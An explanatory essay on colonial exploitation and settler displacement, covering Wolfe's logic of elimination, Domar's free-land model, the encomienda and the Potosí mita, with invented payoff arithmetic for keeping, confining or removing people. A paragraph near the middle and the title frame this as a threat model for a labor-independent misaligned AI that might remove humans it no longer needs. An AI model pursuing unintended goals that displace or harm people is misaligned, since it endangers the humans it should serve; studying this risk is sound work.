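# Exploitation and displacement in colonial history, and what they suggest about AI that needs no human labor

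## Two kinds of colony and the question they raise

Between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries, European powers took control of inhabited land across the Americas, Africa, Asia and the Pacific. What happened to the inhabitants depended partly on what the newcomers wanted from them. Around 1600, a Spanish silver mine owner at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, relied on Andean villagers to dig and carry his ore. Some came for wages and others under the mita, a rotating labor draft that Spain had adapted from an Inca institution. Without these villagers, the mine owner would have gone bankrupt. A sheep farmer in New South Wales in the 1830s did not depend on local labor in this way. He needed grass, water and a few shepherds, and the colony could send him convicts as shepherds. Aboriginal people hunted on the land where his flock grazed, used the same waterholes and sometimes speared his sheep,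 so he would have had more pasture and lost fewer animals if they had disappeared.

The mine owner was no kinder. Mine work killed or crippled many villagers. The owner depended on a steady supply of workers but had very little stake in any one of them, because the next year's draft would replace the men he wore out.

Historians call the arrangement at Potosí exploitation colonialism, or extractive colonialism. In this kind of colony, the colonizer rules a native population and gains mainly from its labor, taxes or produce. Much of that gain often went to the metropole, the home country that governs a colony from a distance. In settler colonialism, the colonizers come to stay and build their own society on native land. Writing in *Australian Book Review*, the historian Lorenzo Veracini defines a settler colony as one that intentionally displaces and eliminates the inhabitants, whereas an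 extractive colony may exploit them for its resources without permanent settlement.

*Colony and Empire, Colonialism and Imperialism* (Kumar, 2021) traces the distinction through several writers who drew it before the current terms existed. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1841 that a conqueror could either subordinate the inhabitants and govern them or replace them with his own people. In 1883 the English historian John Seeley distinguished the colonies that British emigrants had peopled from India, where Europeans were a small minority and ruled by right of conquest. He expected India to become independent one day and the settlement colonies to draw closer to Britain. Latin already had separate words for the two relations. *Imperium* meant command, first of an army and then of a state. *Colonia* came from a verb for tilling the soil, and the Romans used it for a settlement of citizens who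 received land in newly conquered country and served as its garrison.

Seeley grouped South Africa with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but it fits that group poorly because Europeans were a minority in South Africa and its farms and mines ran on African labor. Sorting colonies by continent works no better. Kumar cites a writer who in 1906 assigned "empire" to Asia and "colonization" to the Americas, but that scheme doesn't account for Potosí. Kumar considers it a mistake to divide the concepts by region.

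Most colonies mixed the two. Spaniards in Peru founded cities and stayed for good, but they lived on Andean labor. Cattle stations in northern Australia depended on Aboriginal stockmen. In North America, colonists bought furs from native hunters in one district and drove native farmers off their fields in another. So it is safer to apply the labels to the relation between a group of colonizers and a particular people at a particular time than to a whole territory. That relation could also change within a generation. Such changes help identify causes, because the colonizers' needs changed while the place and often the people stayed the same.

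### Wolfe's argument: land as the motive

The best-known account of why settlers so often got rid of the people they found is *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, by the Australian historian Patrick Wolfe (2006). Wolfe argued that the primary motive is access to territory, and that race, religion and ideas about civilization supply the justifications. Settlers mean to live on the land permanently and hand it to their children, but native societies already occupy it, live from it and have the prior claim. A settler society therefore tends to dissolve native societies, by killing, removal or assimilation, to gain their land. Wolfe called this tendency the logic of elimination. It also has a constructive side, since the settlers build a new society on the land they have seized.

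Wolfe's most quoted phrase is that invasion is "a structure not an event". He meant that the process does not stop when the fighting stops. As long as native people survive as a people, with a claim to the land, settler governments keep finding ways to weaken the claim, and the ways change with circumstances. Frontier killing may give way to forced transfer, then to the division of communal land into private plots, then to boarding schools that take children from their families and raise them as members of the settler society. Someone who looks at these policies one at a time may see cruelty in one decade and misguided benevolence in another. Wolfe saw a single process, because each policy left fewer people able to claim the land as natives. (His critics reply that the scheme is too broad and that it underrates how often settlers lived off native workers.)

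Wolfe's contrast between enslaved Africans and Native Americans bears most directly on labor. Slaveholders gained when the enslaved population grew, because a child born to an enslaved woman was worth money to her owner. Settlers gained when the native population shrank, because fewer people then had a claim to the land they wanted. Wolfe connected this difference to how Americans defined the two races. Under the "one-drop rule", any African ancestor made a person Black, which kept the children of slaveholders and enslaved women in the enslaved population. For Native Americans, officials counted fractions of ancestry, the "blood quantum", so each marriage outside the group reduced the number of people whom the government would recognize as Indians. If prejudice alone had been at work, one would expect the two rules to be similar, but they had opposite effects, and each served the economic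 interests of the slaveholders or settlers.

In *The Settler Complex*, Wolfe (2013) traced the same contrast in the American South from the 1830s onward. Using the historian Ronald Takaki's figures, he compared the removal of some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws with the forced movement of hundreds of thousands of enslaved people into the cotton country. Planters needed land cleared of its owners and a landless workforce, and they obtained both through coercion. Slaves were, in his words, "carefully—albeit not kindly—preserved", and their number kept growing after the United States ended slave imports in 1808. In the earlier *Land, Labor, and Difference*, Wolfe had extended the comparison to Afro-Brazilians and Aboriginal Australians, again asking whether colonizers had exploited each people's land or its labor.

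According to Wolfe, colonists generally began by trying to persuade native people to work for them but soon gave up, except in a few industries such as Andean mining, Australian cattle farming and sexual servitude. He gave several reasons for the failures. Enslaved natives could run away to kin who lived nearby, while Africans shipped across an ocean could not. Settlers who depended on native workers would also have had to keep alive the people whose land they wanted. And many natives died of diseases that the settlers had brought. Settlers explained the failures by calling natives lazy and unreliable, but Wolfe pointed out that colonists elsewhere imported the same people as laborers. Planters in Queensland avoided relying on local Aboriginal people and shipped in Pacific Islanders, including Fijians, while settlers in Fiji dismissed Fijians as unfit for work and brought in laborers from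 South Asia.

The sheep farmer in the opening paragraph did profit from Aboriginal work, which complicates the example. Aboriginal people had burned the country for generations to keep it open and grassy, and Wolfe gave such fire-farming as one example of how natives had improved the land before settlers took it. But that work was already done, so the farmer could benefit from it whether or not the people who had done it, or their children, were still there.

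Wolfe's argument also separates not needing a people's labor from wanting what they hold, two conditions that are easy to confuse. The sheep farmer drove Aboriginal people away because he wanted the grass and the water. Having no use for them as workers meant only that he lost nothing by doing so. Someone who neither needs a people's labor nor wants anything they hold has no material motive to harm or protect them. On this reading, a need for labor restrains a motive that comes from elsewhere. Wolfe's own exceptions give this some support, since colonizers in the Andes and on the cattle stations needed native labor and kept native people close at hand. But the support is weaker than it looks, because the populations also differed. The Andes had a dense farming population with long experience of labor drafts under the Incas, while most of Australia had small groups who moved with the seasons.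 Spaniards may have kept Andeans because they needed them, or they may have come to need them because so many were there and could not easily leave.

### Genocide and elimination

Wolfe held that settler colonialism always tends toward elimination but does not always amount to genocide. The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944. The United Nations General Assembly recognized genocide as a crime under international law in 1946, and the Genocide Convention of 1948 defined it and codified it as a separate crime. The United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes* explains that the crime has a physical and a mental element. The physical element is any one of five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, or forcibly transferring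 its children to another group. The mental element is an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", either in whole or in substantial part. Intent is the hardest element to prove, and an intent only to destroy a group's culture or to disperse its members is not enough.

That narrow wording came out of bargaining between governments. A United Nations fact sheet (2023) describes the definition as a compromise and notes that it covers neither political groups nor "cultural genocide". According to *The Concept of Genocide and the Partial Destruction of the National Group*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, Lemkin thought the final purpose of genocide was to destroy a group's identity and impose the oppressor's on the survivors. Drafts of the treaty from 1947 and 1948 still included this meaning, but the negotiators cut it from the final text. Lemkin's original idea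 is much closer to Wolfe's concept of elimination than the treaty's definition is.

Suppose a government marches a people off its land to make room for farmers and is content for them to live elsewhere. In Wolfe's sense it has eliminated them, because their society no longer keeps settlers from the land. Under the Genocide Convention, dispersal alone is not genocide. The case is harder if officials know that hunger and cold will kill many on the way and send them anyway, because a court would have to decide whether the officials meant the group to die. Removing a group's children can be one of the Convention's five listed acts even if every child survives, and Wolfe thought that some of Australia's assimilation policies clearly fell within the Convention's terms. Genocide also happens where no settlers are taking land, as in Rwanda in 1994. "Elimination" is therefore too coarse a word for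 comparing what happened to people in different colonies. It covers peoples whom settlers shot, moved or absorbed, though most of the individuals who were moved or absorbed may have lived.

### Introduced disease

A great many deaths in both kinds of colony came from infections that the colonizers carried. Smallpox, measles and influenza had circulated in Europe, Asia and Africa for centuries, but the peoples of the Americas and Australia had never been exposed to them. Hardly anyone there had immunity from an earlier infection, so an epidemic could sicken a whole village at once, leaving nobody to fetch water or bring in the harvest. Central Mexico lost the great majority of its people in the century after the Spanish conquest, although the conquerors lived on native tribute and wanted the people who paid it alive. Near Sydney, smallpox broke out in 1789, a year after the first British colonists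 landed and before they held much land; historians still dispute its source. Colonizers often made such epidemics deadlier by overworking people, crowding them into missions or cutting them off from their food.

Because of disease, a death toll alone is poor evidence of what colonizers wanted. Their conduct before and after an epidemic is better evidence, such as whether they tried to save the remaining workers and spread the labor among them or moved their herds onto the empty land. Disease also makes it harder to tell cause from effect. Where it killed most of the potential workers, colonizers turned to labor from elsewhere and then had little need of the survivors. So if a colony had few natives and no demand for their labor, a historian cannot assume that the lack of demand explains why there were so few.

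These cases bear on artificial intelligence because developers may one day build labor-independent AI, which could maintain and extend its own hardware, energy supply and production without the human work that AI systems still need. If conquered people were kept alive because their labor was needed, what would happen to humans alongside an AI that doesn't need theirs? The question matters most for a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend.

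## When a conqueror gains by keeping, confining or removing people

Conquered people were worth something to a colonizer as workers, and they stood in his way if he wanted their land. Simple arithmetic shows how the two considerations combine. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers. It counts only the colonizer's gain, in arbitrary units, per native person per year. He has four basic choices:

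- Exploit: E = y − s − g. The person's output is y, the cost of upkeep or wages is s, and the cost of guarding is g.
- Remove: R = r − k. The freed land is worth r a year, and k is the cost of removal, spread over the years for which the colonizer enjoys the land.
- Confine: C = φr − h. The colonizer takes a share φ of the land, leaves the person on the rest and pays h for the confinement.
- Leave alone: 0.

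Removal here means driving people away or killing them, since either frees the land. A colonizer can also confine people to a labor reserve too small or too poor to support them, which forces them to work for settlers and yields C + E. In the examples below, confinement frees nine-tenths of the land (φ = 0.9).

| Case | y | s | g | r | k | h | Exploit | Remove | Confine | Labor reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
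| Mining district | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | −0.1 | 4.9 |
| Sheep frontier, cheap confinement | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Sheep frontier, costly confinement | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Settler farms short of workers | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 8.4 |

In the mining district, the colonizer gains 5 from each worker and nothing from removal. The land is worth so little that confining people to a corner of it would lose money. On the sheep frontier, a native worker costs more to feed and guard than he produces, while the pasture is worth 6. Confinement is slightly more profitable than removal when it costs 1, but if fighting raises that cost to 3, removal becomes the most profitable choice. The settler farmers want both land and workers. They would gain 4 from either exploitation or removal, but a labor reserve brings them 8.4 because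 it gives them most of the land and keeps the workers nearby.

If the colonizer leaves people on all their land, it gains more by keeping them than by removing them only when E is greater than r − k, meaning their labor is worth more than the land net of the cost of clearing it. A labor reserve lowers this threshold to (1 − φ)r + h − k. On the sheep frontier with costly confinement, the reserve's threshold is 0.6 + 3 − 2 = 1.6, so a worker there would have to produce more than 7.6 instead of 5 before the colonizer did better by keeping him.

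Sometimes the colonizer does best to leave people alone, which yields zero. If the land on the sheep frontier with cheap confinement is worth 1 instead of 6, exploitation and removal each lose 1, and confinement loses 0.1, so he does best to stay away. The people's labor is as useless to him as before but, as Wolfe's argument implies, that alone gives him no reason to remove them.

Even where E is high, an employer can raise it further for a few years by cutting s below what a worker needs to survive, if someone else has to replace the workers who die, as Andean villages did at Potosí.

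### Free land and forced labor

What an employer must pay a worker depends on what else the worker could do. The Dutch ethnologist Herman Nieboer based his explanation of slavery on this idea. His *Slavery as an Industrial System* (1910) compared reports on small-scale societies around the world and listed which of them kept slaves. Where resources are "open," in his terms, anyone can make a living from unclaimed land, so nobody has to work for another person, and those who want laborers must compel them. Where resources are "closed," all usable land has an owner, and people without land must ask the owners for work. Nieboer concluded that slavery and serfdom generally exist only where resources are open.

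He also found exceptions that are relevant to the sheep frontier. Slavery had little economic importance among herding peoples, even though many of them had plenty of grass. Herding needed few workers, and a family without animals could not live off the grass alone, so poor men offered to work for the owners of herds.

The economist Evsey Domar later revived the argument with a simple model. Suppose a family can grow 10 units of food a year on free land and needs 4 to live. It will not work for anyone who pays less than 10, so a landowner who hires it must hand over the whole harvest. If the law forbids the family to leave, he can take 6 units and let it keep 4. Domar (1969) therefore argued in *The Causes of Slavery* that a farming society can have any two of free land, free peasants, and landowners who live without working, but never all three.

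Domar took the idea from Russian history. Before 1550 Russian peasants were free. Moscow was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers with estates, which were worthless without peasants to farm them. From 1552 onward Russia conquered the Volga region, and many peasants left the center for the better soil there. Landowners competed for those who remained, and the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move. By the middle of the seventeenth century they were serfs.

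Free land alone did not produce serfdom. In the northern United States it produced family farms, because no government bound farm workers to a landlord. Domar accepted that free land was neither necessary nor sufficient for serfdom and that his model did not explain the government's choice. The best-known difficulty for the model is the Black Death, which left England with much land and few workers after 1348, yet serfdom did not return. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* summarizes the opposite view, that scarcity weakened serfdom because peasants could find vacant holdings elsewhere. A shortage of workers gives employers more reason to hold on to them but also gives workers better places to go. Which effect is stronger depends on whether employers can act together and have the government's support.

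Domar also did not expect better technology to end forced labor on its own. An owner gains by replacing a slave with a free worker only if the free worker's extra output exceeds his extra cost. New techniques may raise free workers' output, but they may also raise their wages. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which separated cotton fiber from seed, made slavery in the American South much more profitable.

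Domar thought the South fitted his hypothesis almost too easily, since it had vast areas of empty, fertile land and needed workers. But much of that land was empty only because the United States had removed the Choctaws, Creeks and other nations. Domar's model takes the empty land as given, so it can explain why planters forced people to work but not why they forced Africans to work and sent the Choctaws away.

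In the payoff comparison, free land raises a free worker's wage to y, so E is at most zero. Coercion lowers s again but raises g, which was often high for native workers because they could escape to their kin. Taking their land also lowered s, because people who can no longer feed themselves will accept lower wages. The sum C + E may therefore understate what a colonizer gains from a labor reserve, since confinement itself makes labor cheaper.

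### Wakefield's price for land

The same problem arose with settlers. In the 1820s the English reformer Edward Gibbon Wakefield wanted colonies that could do without slaves and convicts. He set out a plan in his 1829 pamphlet *A Letter from Sydney*, and within two years the British government had applied parts of it in Australia. Harris and La Croix (2020), in *Understanding the Gains to Capitalists from Colonization*, explain how the plan was supposed to work.

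Free laborers who arrived in a colony with cheap land would soon leave their employers and farm for themselves. Wakefield proposed that the government sell land at a "sufficient price", high enough that a newcomer had to work for wages for some years before he could buy any. The proceeds would pay for the passage of more workers, who would replace those who had saved enough to leave. Wakefield first put the price at £2 an acre but then decided it had to vary with wages, climate and the cost of living. His contemporary Robert Torrens gave the example of a laborer who earned 40 shillings a year and saved half. At 72 shillings an acre, he would need more than three and a half years to buy one acre.

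Wakefield's favorite evidence was the Swan River colony, which British settlers founded in Western Australia in 1829. Land there cost one shilling and sixpence an acre, and he claimed that the colony failed because laborers deserted their employers to buy their own. Karl Marx attacked Wakefield's system in *Capital* but repeated the story. Harris and La Croix reject it. The colony's promoters had exaggerated the quality of the soil, and the fertile land was a narrow belt along the rivers. Settlers scattered in search of more, and bad reports soon stopped further migration. Swan River is poor evidence that cheap land alone ruins a colony, although cheap land did give laborers a reason to leave their employers.

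Harris and La Croix compare his plan with colonies such as nineteenth-century India and Nigeria, where investors relied on a large native workforce. They start from a model by the economist Robert Lucas. Let x be capital per worker, f(x) the output per worker, and i the return that investors could earn at home. Competing investors would bring in capital until an extra unit earned no more than it would at home, so that f′(x) = i. But more capital also makes workers more productive and raises their wages. A colonial government that acts for all the investors together takes this into account and stops sooner, at the point where

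f′(x) = i − x f″(x).

Each addition of capital raises output by less than the one before (f″(x) is negative), so the return in the colony stays above i. The extra profit comes out of native wages. In the version for settler colonies, x stands for land per worker instead. The government restricts land sales and brings in laborers, and the extra profit comes out of the settlers' wages.

South Australia, where British settlement began in 1836, put the plan into practice. Disease had reduced the Aboriginal population, and the survivors resisted the seizure of their land, so colonists could expect little labor from them. The colony sold land taken from Aboriginal people and used the revenue to pay most of the cost of bringing workers from Britain, who made Aboriginal labor less necessary. In this way, a large r can lower the value of native workers as well as raise the gain from removing them.

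### Killing to reduce the number of claimants

Economists have also modeled mass killing directly. In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) ask when a group in power gains by reducing another group's size. In their model, one of two groups controls the government at the start. Both decide whether to fight and how hard, and their efforts determine the chance that the group out of power takes over. Whichever group then holds power can kill members of the other. The analysis extends to forced displacement, which also reduces the other group's numbers.

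When a ruling group kills or expels its opponents, fewer people have a claim on the country's future income, but fewer people are left to produce it. Suppose an oil field yields 1,000 a year and the country's rules give each of its 100 people an equal share. The ruling group has 60 members, so it receives 600, and it would receive the other 400 if the remaining 40 people were gone. But it would also lose the tax it collects on their work. If that tax is 12 per person, the group would lose 480 and end up 80 worse off. If it is 5 per person, the group would lose only 200 and end up 200 better off.

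These invented figures show why Esteban and colleagues expect mass killings to be most likely where income from natural resources is large and where labor is unproductive. They also expect more killing in polarized societies, in which the opposing groups are large and similar in size.

They also predict that rules obliging the group in power to share resource income can make mass killing more likely. In the example, the 40 people are a burden to the rulers because each has a right to 10 a year. If the rulers could keep all the oil money, they would gain nothing by killing anyone, so the right to a share endangers people who have no other protection.

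Ancient Sparta shows both sides of the trade-off. The Spartans lived off the helots, a subject people who farmed their land and greatly outnumbered them. Killing all the helots would have ruined Sparta, but the Spartans feared a revolt. According to the Greek historian Thucydides, they once invited the helots to name the men who had served Sparta best in war, as if to free them. The Spartans then secretly killed about two thousand of those chosen, because they thought the boldest were the most likely to rebel. A ruler who needs a people's labor may still want to kill its potential leaders, whose g is far above the average, and an average payoff per person hides this.

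Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions by comparing countries and by comparing which ethnic groups became victims. Both tests supported the role of oil, gas and diamonds. However, the data come from civil conflicts after 1945, not from colonies. A government that kills people to keep oil revenue resembles a settler who wanted pasture, but the settler usually had no obligation to share the pasture's yield with its former owners, who were in his way because they lived there. The tests therefore make it more plausible that valuable resources and unproductive labor endanger a people, but they do not show how much either mattered on a colonial frontier.

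### Theft, resistance and the price of land

So far, the people whom the colonizer exploits or removes have done little in response. *The Profitability of Colonialism* (Grossman and Iyigun, 1993) models a colony where they can steal. A home government licenses firms to invest there, and native families divide their time between wage work, work for themselves and banditry against the firms. If banditry is ineffective, the colony is profitable as long as the share of output that goes to profit exceeds the cost of capital. If banditry is effective, the government must allow enough investment to raise wages above what a bandit can take. Better opportunities for theft therefore raise native incomes, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, the government never founds the colony, or may abandon an existing one if theft becomes much easier after the investment is made.

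In Grossman and Iyigun's model, the native population gains when a colony begins because the model assumes that firms hire workers in a competitive market. This result would not hold for miners drafted by officials. The model also leaves out natural resources, and its examples come mainly from European and Japanese colonies in parts of Asia. The colonizer has no reason to want the natives gone, so he leaves when their labor is no longer profitable. The model compares only two payoffs for him, E with a colony and 0 without one.

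Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* focuses on land instead. In its model, American settlers combine raiding and trading for land, which earlier economists had treated as alternatives. The settlers first choose a level of violence, which includes threats and the disruption of food supplies, and the native people choose how strongly to resist. The settlers then offer a payment for the land, and if the native people refuse, the two sides go to war.

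The settlers use violence before offering to buy the land because it lets them pay less. They use more of it when violence is easy for them, when resistance is harder for the native people, and when those people are more attached to the land. A people that relies on settlers' goods is more likely to sell because it values the payment more. When outsiders make resistance easier by supporting the native side, the settlers use less violence and pay more.

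The settlers thus partly control the cost of removal, k. They can drive away game or let people go hungry for a few years, and then buy the land for much less. A signed treaty and a payment are therefore weak evidence that a people gave up its land freely.

### What the payoffs leave out

Colonizers did not always know their own interests or act on them. Wolfe gives examples of settlers who dismissed local people as lazy while planters elsewhere imported the same people as workers. These examples suggest that contempt could distort an employer's estimate of y. Belief could also restrain colonizers, as when a missionary or an official thought it a sin to kill people, even though clearing their land would have been profitable. Fear led settlers to attack neighbors who had no plans to attack them. After a killing, armed men might take revenge on the nearest camp, including people who worked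 for them.

It is more useful to count only material gains and losses, and to look for cases in which colonizers destroyed people whose labor they were profitably using. If the model also added fear to the expense of guarding people, counted revenge as a benefit, and let any motive take any value, it would fit every outcome and so explain nothing.

The arithmetic also treats the colonizers as a single person. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo explicitly combine the government, militias and individual settlers into one player. In practice, one colonist often gained at another's expense. On the settler farms discussed earlier, a labor reserve was worth 8.4 and removal only 4. A farmer who employs native workers gains 4 from each. His neighbor employs none and would like their land, which is worth 6 to him. If the army will clear it with government money, the neighbor has good reason to demand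 removal, even though the colonists as a whole would be worse off. The outcome then depends on which of the two has more influence over the government.

Settlers can also race one another to claim land. In *A Model of Enclosures*, Baker and Conning (2025) study many separate claimants fencing off land that other people have been using. If the claimants owe the displaced users no compensation, one claim can make the next more attractive. The displaced people crowd onto the remaining land or look for wage work, which makes labor cheaper and land more profitable to own. Claimants may then seize land too early and waste much of its value on holding it.

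## Spanish America: native labor under the encomienda and the mita

Spanish conquerors competed for native workers more than for land. The Crown could not afford to send professional armies to the Americas, so it licensed private expeditions whose leaders raised their own money and expected a return. To hold the territory, it had to reward these men enough to keep them there, but not enough to let them defy the king. Abad and Maurer (2021) explain in *Forced Labor in Colonial Spanish America* that the Crown rewarded them largely with the labor of the conquered.

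### How the encomienda worked

The main reward was the encomienda, a grant from the Crown, or an official acting for it, that gave a colonist the right to tribute and labor from a named native community. The word means roughly "trusteeship." The holder, or encomendero, was supposed to protect the community and have its people taught the Catholic faith. According to the reference article *Encomienda*, he also promised to settle in the nearest Spanish town. The grant gave him neither land nor legal authority over the people, though many holders assumed that authority anyway.

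Healthy men between 18 and 50 owed the tribute, which they paid in goods, labor or, later, money. Native lords, whom the Spaniards called caciques, were exempt, as were their eldest sons. At first each encomienda holder decided how much to demand. He seldom dealt with individual villagers and instead went to the cacique, who collected the goods and sent men to work.

To draw labor from native communities, the Spaniards needed lords whom people were used to obeying. *Indigenous Origins of Colonial Institutions* (Arias and Girod, 2012) describes what they found in central Mexico. Each city-state had a ruler, counselors and district officials, who collected tribute and called out commoners in rotation for public works. Many of these states in turn paid tribute to the Aztec empire. Hernán Cortés, who conquered the empire in 1521, replaced its rulers with Spaniards and left most of the structure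 below them in place. The Incas had likewise drafted labor in Peru. By controlling a few lords, a small number of Spaniards could live off thousands of farmers, who could not easily abandon their fields.

### Where it yielded little

Northern Mexico had no such structure for the Spaniards to take over. The Chichimecs moved about, lived largely by hunting and gathering, and had no chiefs who could order them to pay tribute. They fought the Spaniards for more than a generation. In some areas peace came only after the Spaniards offered Chichimec leaders food, clothing, land and farm tools. When prospectors found silver near Zacatecas in 1546, hardly anyone lived there, and the mine owners came to rely on free workers paid in wages and a share of the ore. Some encomienda labor survived farther north, but a chief of the Concho people reported that he could hardly fill his quota because his people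 had fled.

Paraguay had more farmers but no large state. *Coerced indigenous labor and free mestizo peasantry* (Pastore, 1990) describes how Spaniards first allied with the Guaraní-speaking Carios and married Cario women. They then used these ties to extract more and more labor, and eventually raided friendly villages for slaves. In 1556 the governor assigned 27,000 men to some of the Spaniards in Asunción. The encomienda took two forms. In one, men served in turns, which officials had cut to two months a year by the early seventeenth century. In the other, people lived in their master's household and worked for him all year.

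The colonists had to create some of the authority they had found already in place in Mexico. They gathered villagers into supervised towns and set up a native hierarchy more elaborate than any that had existed in the region. Even so, by the early seventeenth century the native population was a fraction of its former size, and the encomiendas had shrunk with it.

### How many people died, and from what

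Spaniards formally introduced the encomienda in 1497 on Hispaniola, the Caribbean island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. Nobody had counted its people, the Taíno, before Columbus arrived in 1492. *The Decline of the Tainos, 1492-1542* (2021) estimates 100,000 to 1,000,000, while SourceWatch's *Taino* reports modern estimates from 60,000 to 8 million. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and the best-known critic of the conquest, claimed three to four million, but History Reclaimed points out that he arrived after the decline had begun and relied on secondhand reports.

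In 1514 Spanish officials counted the Taíno to allot them to colonists as laborers, and found 26,000. The population had by then fallen by between 57 percent and more than 99 percent, depending on the estimate of its original size. By 1548 fewer than 500 remained. Deaths explain only part of this decline. Many Taíno fled to remote parts of the island, and some women married Spaniards and had children whom officials might not count as Taíno.

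An article in Bunk describes how the causes of death were connected. Colonists took men from the villages to dig gold and work on plantations, so the men could not plant crops and people starved. Many thousands died of smallpox, measles and other diseases, hundreds died in fighting, and some killed themselves to escape subjugation. Smallpox cannot explain the early losses, since the island's first well-documented epidemic began in 1518, four years after the count. Other infections may have arrived earlier. Cook (2002) recounts how scholars drew very different conclusions about disease from the same research, and how new evidence emerged in the 1980s when nine letters from Columbus to the Spanish monarchs were found. Hunger and overwork also made infections deadlier, so no one can divide the deaths neatly among the causes.

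Abad and Maurer put the losses in Mexico and Peru at between one-third and nine-tenths of the pre-contact population, and attribute them to disease, war and social disruption. Estimates of central Mexico's population before the conquest range from about 5 million to 25 million. In Peru, a Spanish census of 1572 recorded 1,077,697 native people. If all the losses had come before that census, a one-third loss would imply an original population of about 1.6 million, and a nine-tenths loss nearly 11 million. Even scholars who favor low figures accept a large decline. Ángel Rosenblat, cited in Livi Bacci (2003), estimated that the whole Americas had only 13 million people in 1492 and 2.5 million fewer by 1570.

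Ship manifests suggest that slave traders took more than 99,000 captives from Nicaragua to Panama between 1530 and 1536, many of them to build roads. A survey of Nicaragua in 1548 or 1549 found only 42,000 to 58,000 people in tribute-paying households.

### Why colonists used up their workers

The colonists knew they needed native labor. Columbus wrote in 1505 that the Indians of Hispaniola "were and are its very wealth", because they grew the food and dug the gold. But a colonist who overworked them kept the extra output, while others bore much of the later loss.

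The mining example from the payoff comparison shows how this could happen. The employer there gained 5 a year from each worker after spending 4 on his upkeep. If the employer cuts the upkeep to 2, he gains 7 a year, but the worker dies after three years. He makes 21 in that time instead of 15, but he would have made 100 by keeping the man for twenty years. An employer who expects to lose the worker within a little over four years anyway makes more by working him to death. If somebody else will supply replacements, he can go on making 7 a year indefinitely.

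An encomendero might lose his workers through royal confiscation, an epidemic or his own death. He could not legally sell the grant and could leave it to an heir only under royal rules that kept changing. Yeager (1995), in *Encomienda or Slavery*, argues that these limits gave colonists an incentive to deplete native labor faster than outright owners would have, and that this reduced the Crown's revenue. In Yeager's view, the Crown accepted the loss because the encomienda kept colonists under control and satisfied its ideological bias against slavery. *Government, taxation, coercion, and ideology* (1998), a comment in the same journal, criticized conceptual and empirical weaknesses in this account.

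Contemporaries in Paraguay also blamed the time limits on grants for the abuse of workers, and Cortés came to favor perpetual encomiendas. But colonists stood to gain from permanent grants. Secure ownership also did not protect workers where replacements were cheap, as the deaths of enslaved Africans on Caribbean sugar plantations showed.

Missions in Paraguay allow a rough comparison of native populations with and without the encomienda. Between 1660 and 1680 the Crown exempted the Jesuit missions from it, and their population grew despite repeated epidemics. In the Franciscan missions, which remained subject to it, the population began to grow only toward the middle of the eighteenth century, and more slowly. This fits the view that the labor demands were killing people or driving them away. However, the Jesuits had also armed their missions and defeated the slave raiders from Brazil, so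 the exemption cannot explain all of the difference.

*Extractive Labor* (Scarritt, 2024) explains mainly by race and social rank why colonizers killed the workers they depended on. Scarritt argues that scholars of settler colonialism cannot explain this because they treat eliminating a people and exploiting its labor as opposites. He compares early colonial Peru with what is now the United States, both at first settlement and decades later, when colonial rule had become racial. He says elites in both places wanted lasting inequality more than land. They came to use race to mark certain workers as disposable and to profit by using up their lives, a system he calls "extractive labor".

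This helps explain whom the colonists thought they could treat this way, which the arithmetic does not. But it works less well for northern Mexico, where mine owners offered workers a share of the ore. Workers there could leave and were hard to replace, which suggests that contempt was most deadly where employers lost little by it. The comparison makes dependence on labor less reassuring, because a colonizer can need a people's labor and still destroy them if no one who controls the workers expects to suffer from losing them.

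### Las Casas, the New Laws and the revolt in Peru

The Crown had more reason than any encomendero to think ahead. It collected a fifth of the silver output and tribute from native people, and it expected to rule for generations. It also feared that the encomenderos would become a hereditary nobility strong enough to break away.

Las Casas and other clergy pressed the Crown to act on moral grounds. Las Casas had held native laborers himself before he turned against the system. The Crown had already issued the Laws of Burgos in 1512, which kept the encomienda but set out the holders' duties. The laws failed to stop colonists on Hispaniola from treating the Taíno as slaves. In 1530 the Crown banned the direct enslavement of Indians but still allowed Spaniards to buy slaves from native rulers, which left the Nicaraguan slave trade open. The New Laws of 1542 prohibited Indian slavery altogether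 and declared that encomiendas could not be transferred or inherited, so that each would return to the Crown when its holder died.

In Peru the encomenderos rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, a brother of the country's conqueror, and in 1546 they killed the viceroy sent to enforce the laws. The Crown had already withdrawn the ban on inheritance. A new royal envoy won over many of the rebels and had Pizarro executed in 1548. Settlers in Mexico also came close to revolt. The Crown went on granting extensions to individual families.

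The retreat was only partial, because the ban on Indian slavery remained and the Crown gradually took control of what encomienda holders could demand. From the 1540s officials surveyed villages and set their tribute. In 1549 the Crown forbade holders to take tribute as labor, though enforcement took much longer. In 1610 it tried to reclaim vacant encomiendas, but the holders resisted again and the Crown settled for a surtax, which raised 121,547 pesos over two decades instead of the expected 700,000. The Crown abolished most encomiendas only between 1718 and 1721.

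Encomiendas lost much of their value as the native population fell and employers competed for the remaining workers. After epidemics in 1576–81, officials in the Valley of Mexico had to draft five times as large a share of the men to supply farms with the same number of laborers. Workers resisted, rural wages rose, and the government ended the farm draft in 1632. Contrary to Domar's expectation, the scarcity of workers weakened forced labor.

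### The draft for Potosí

In the Andes the Crown itself ran the largest labor draft, the mita. Prospectors found silver at Potosí in 1545, and at first free workers dug much of it. Then epidemics reduced the supply of labor and raised wages, and in 1573 Viceroy Francisco de Toledo introduced the mita. Under the Incas most men had done their labor duty near home, but Toledo's draft sent men up to 1,000 kilometers to the mines of Potosí or to Huancavelica, which supplied the mercury used to refine the silver.

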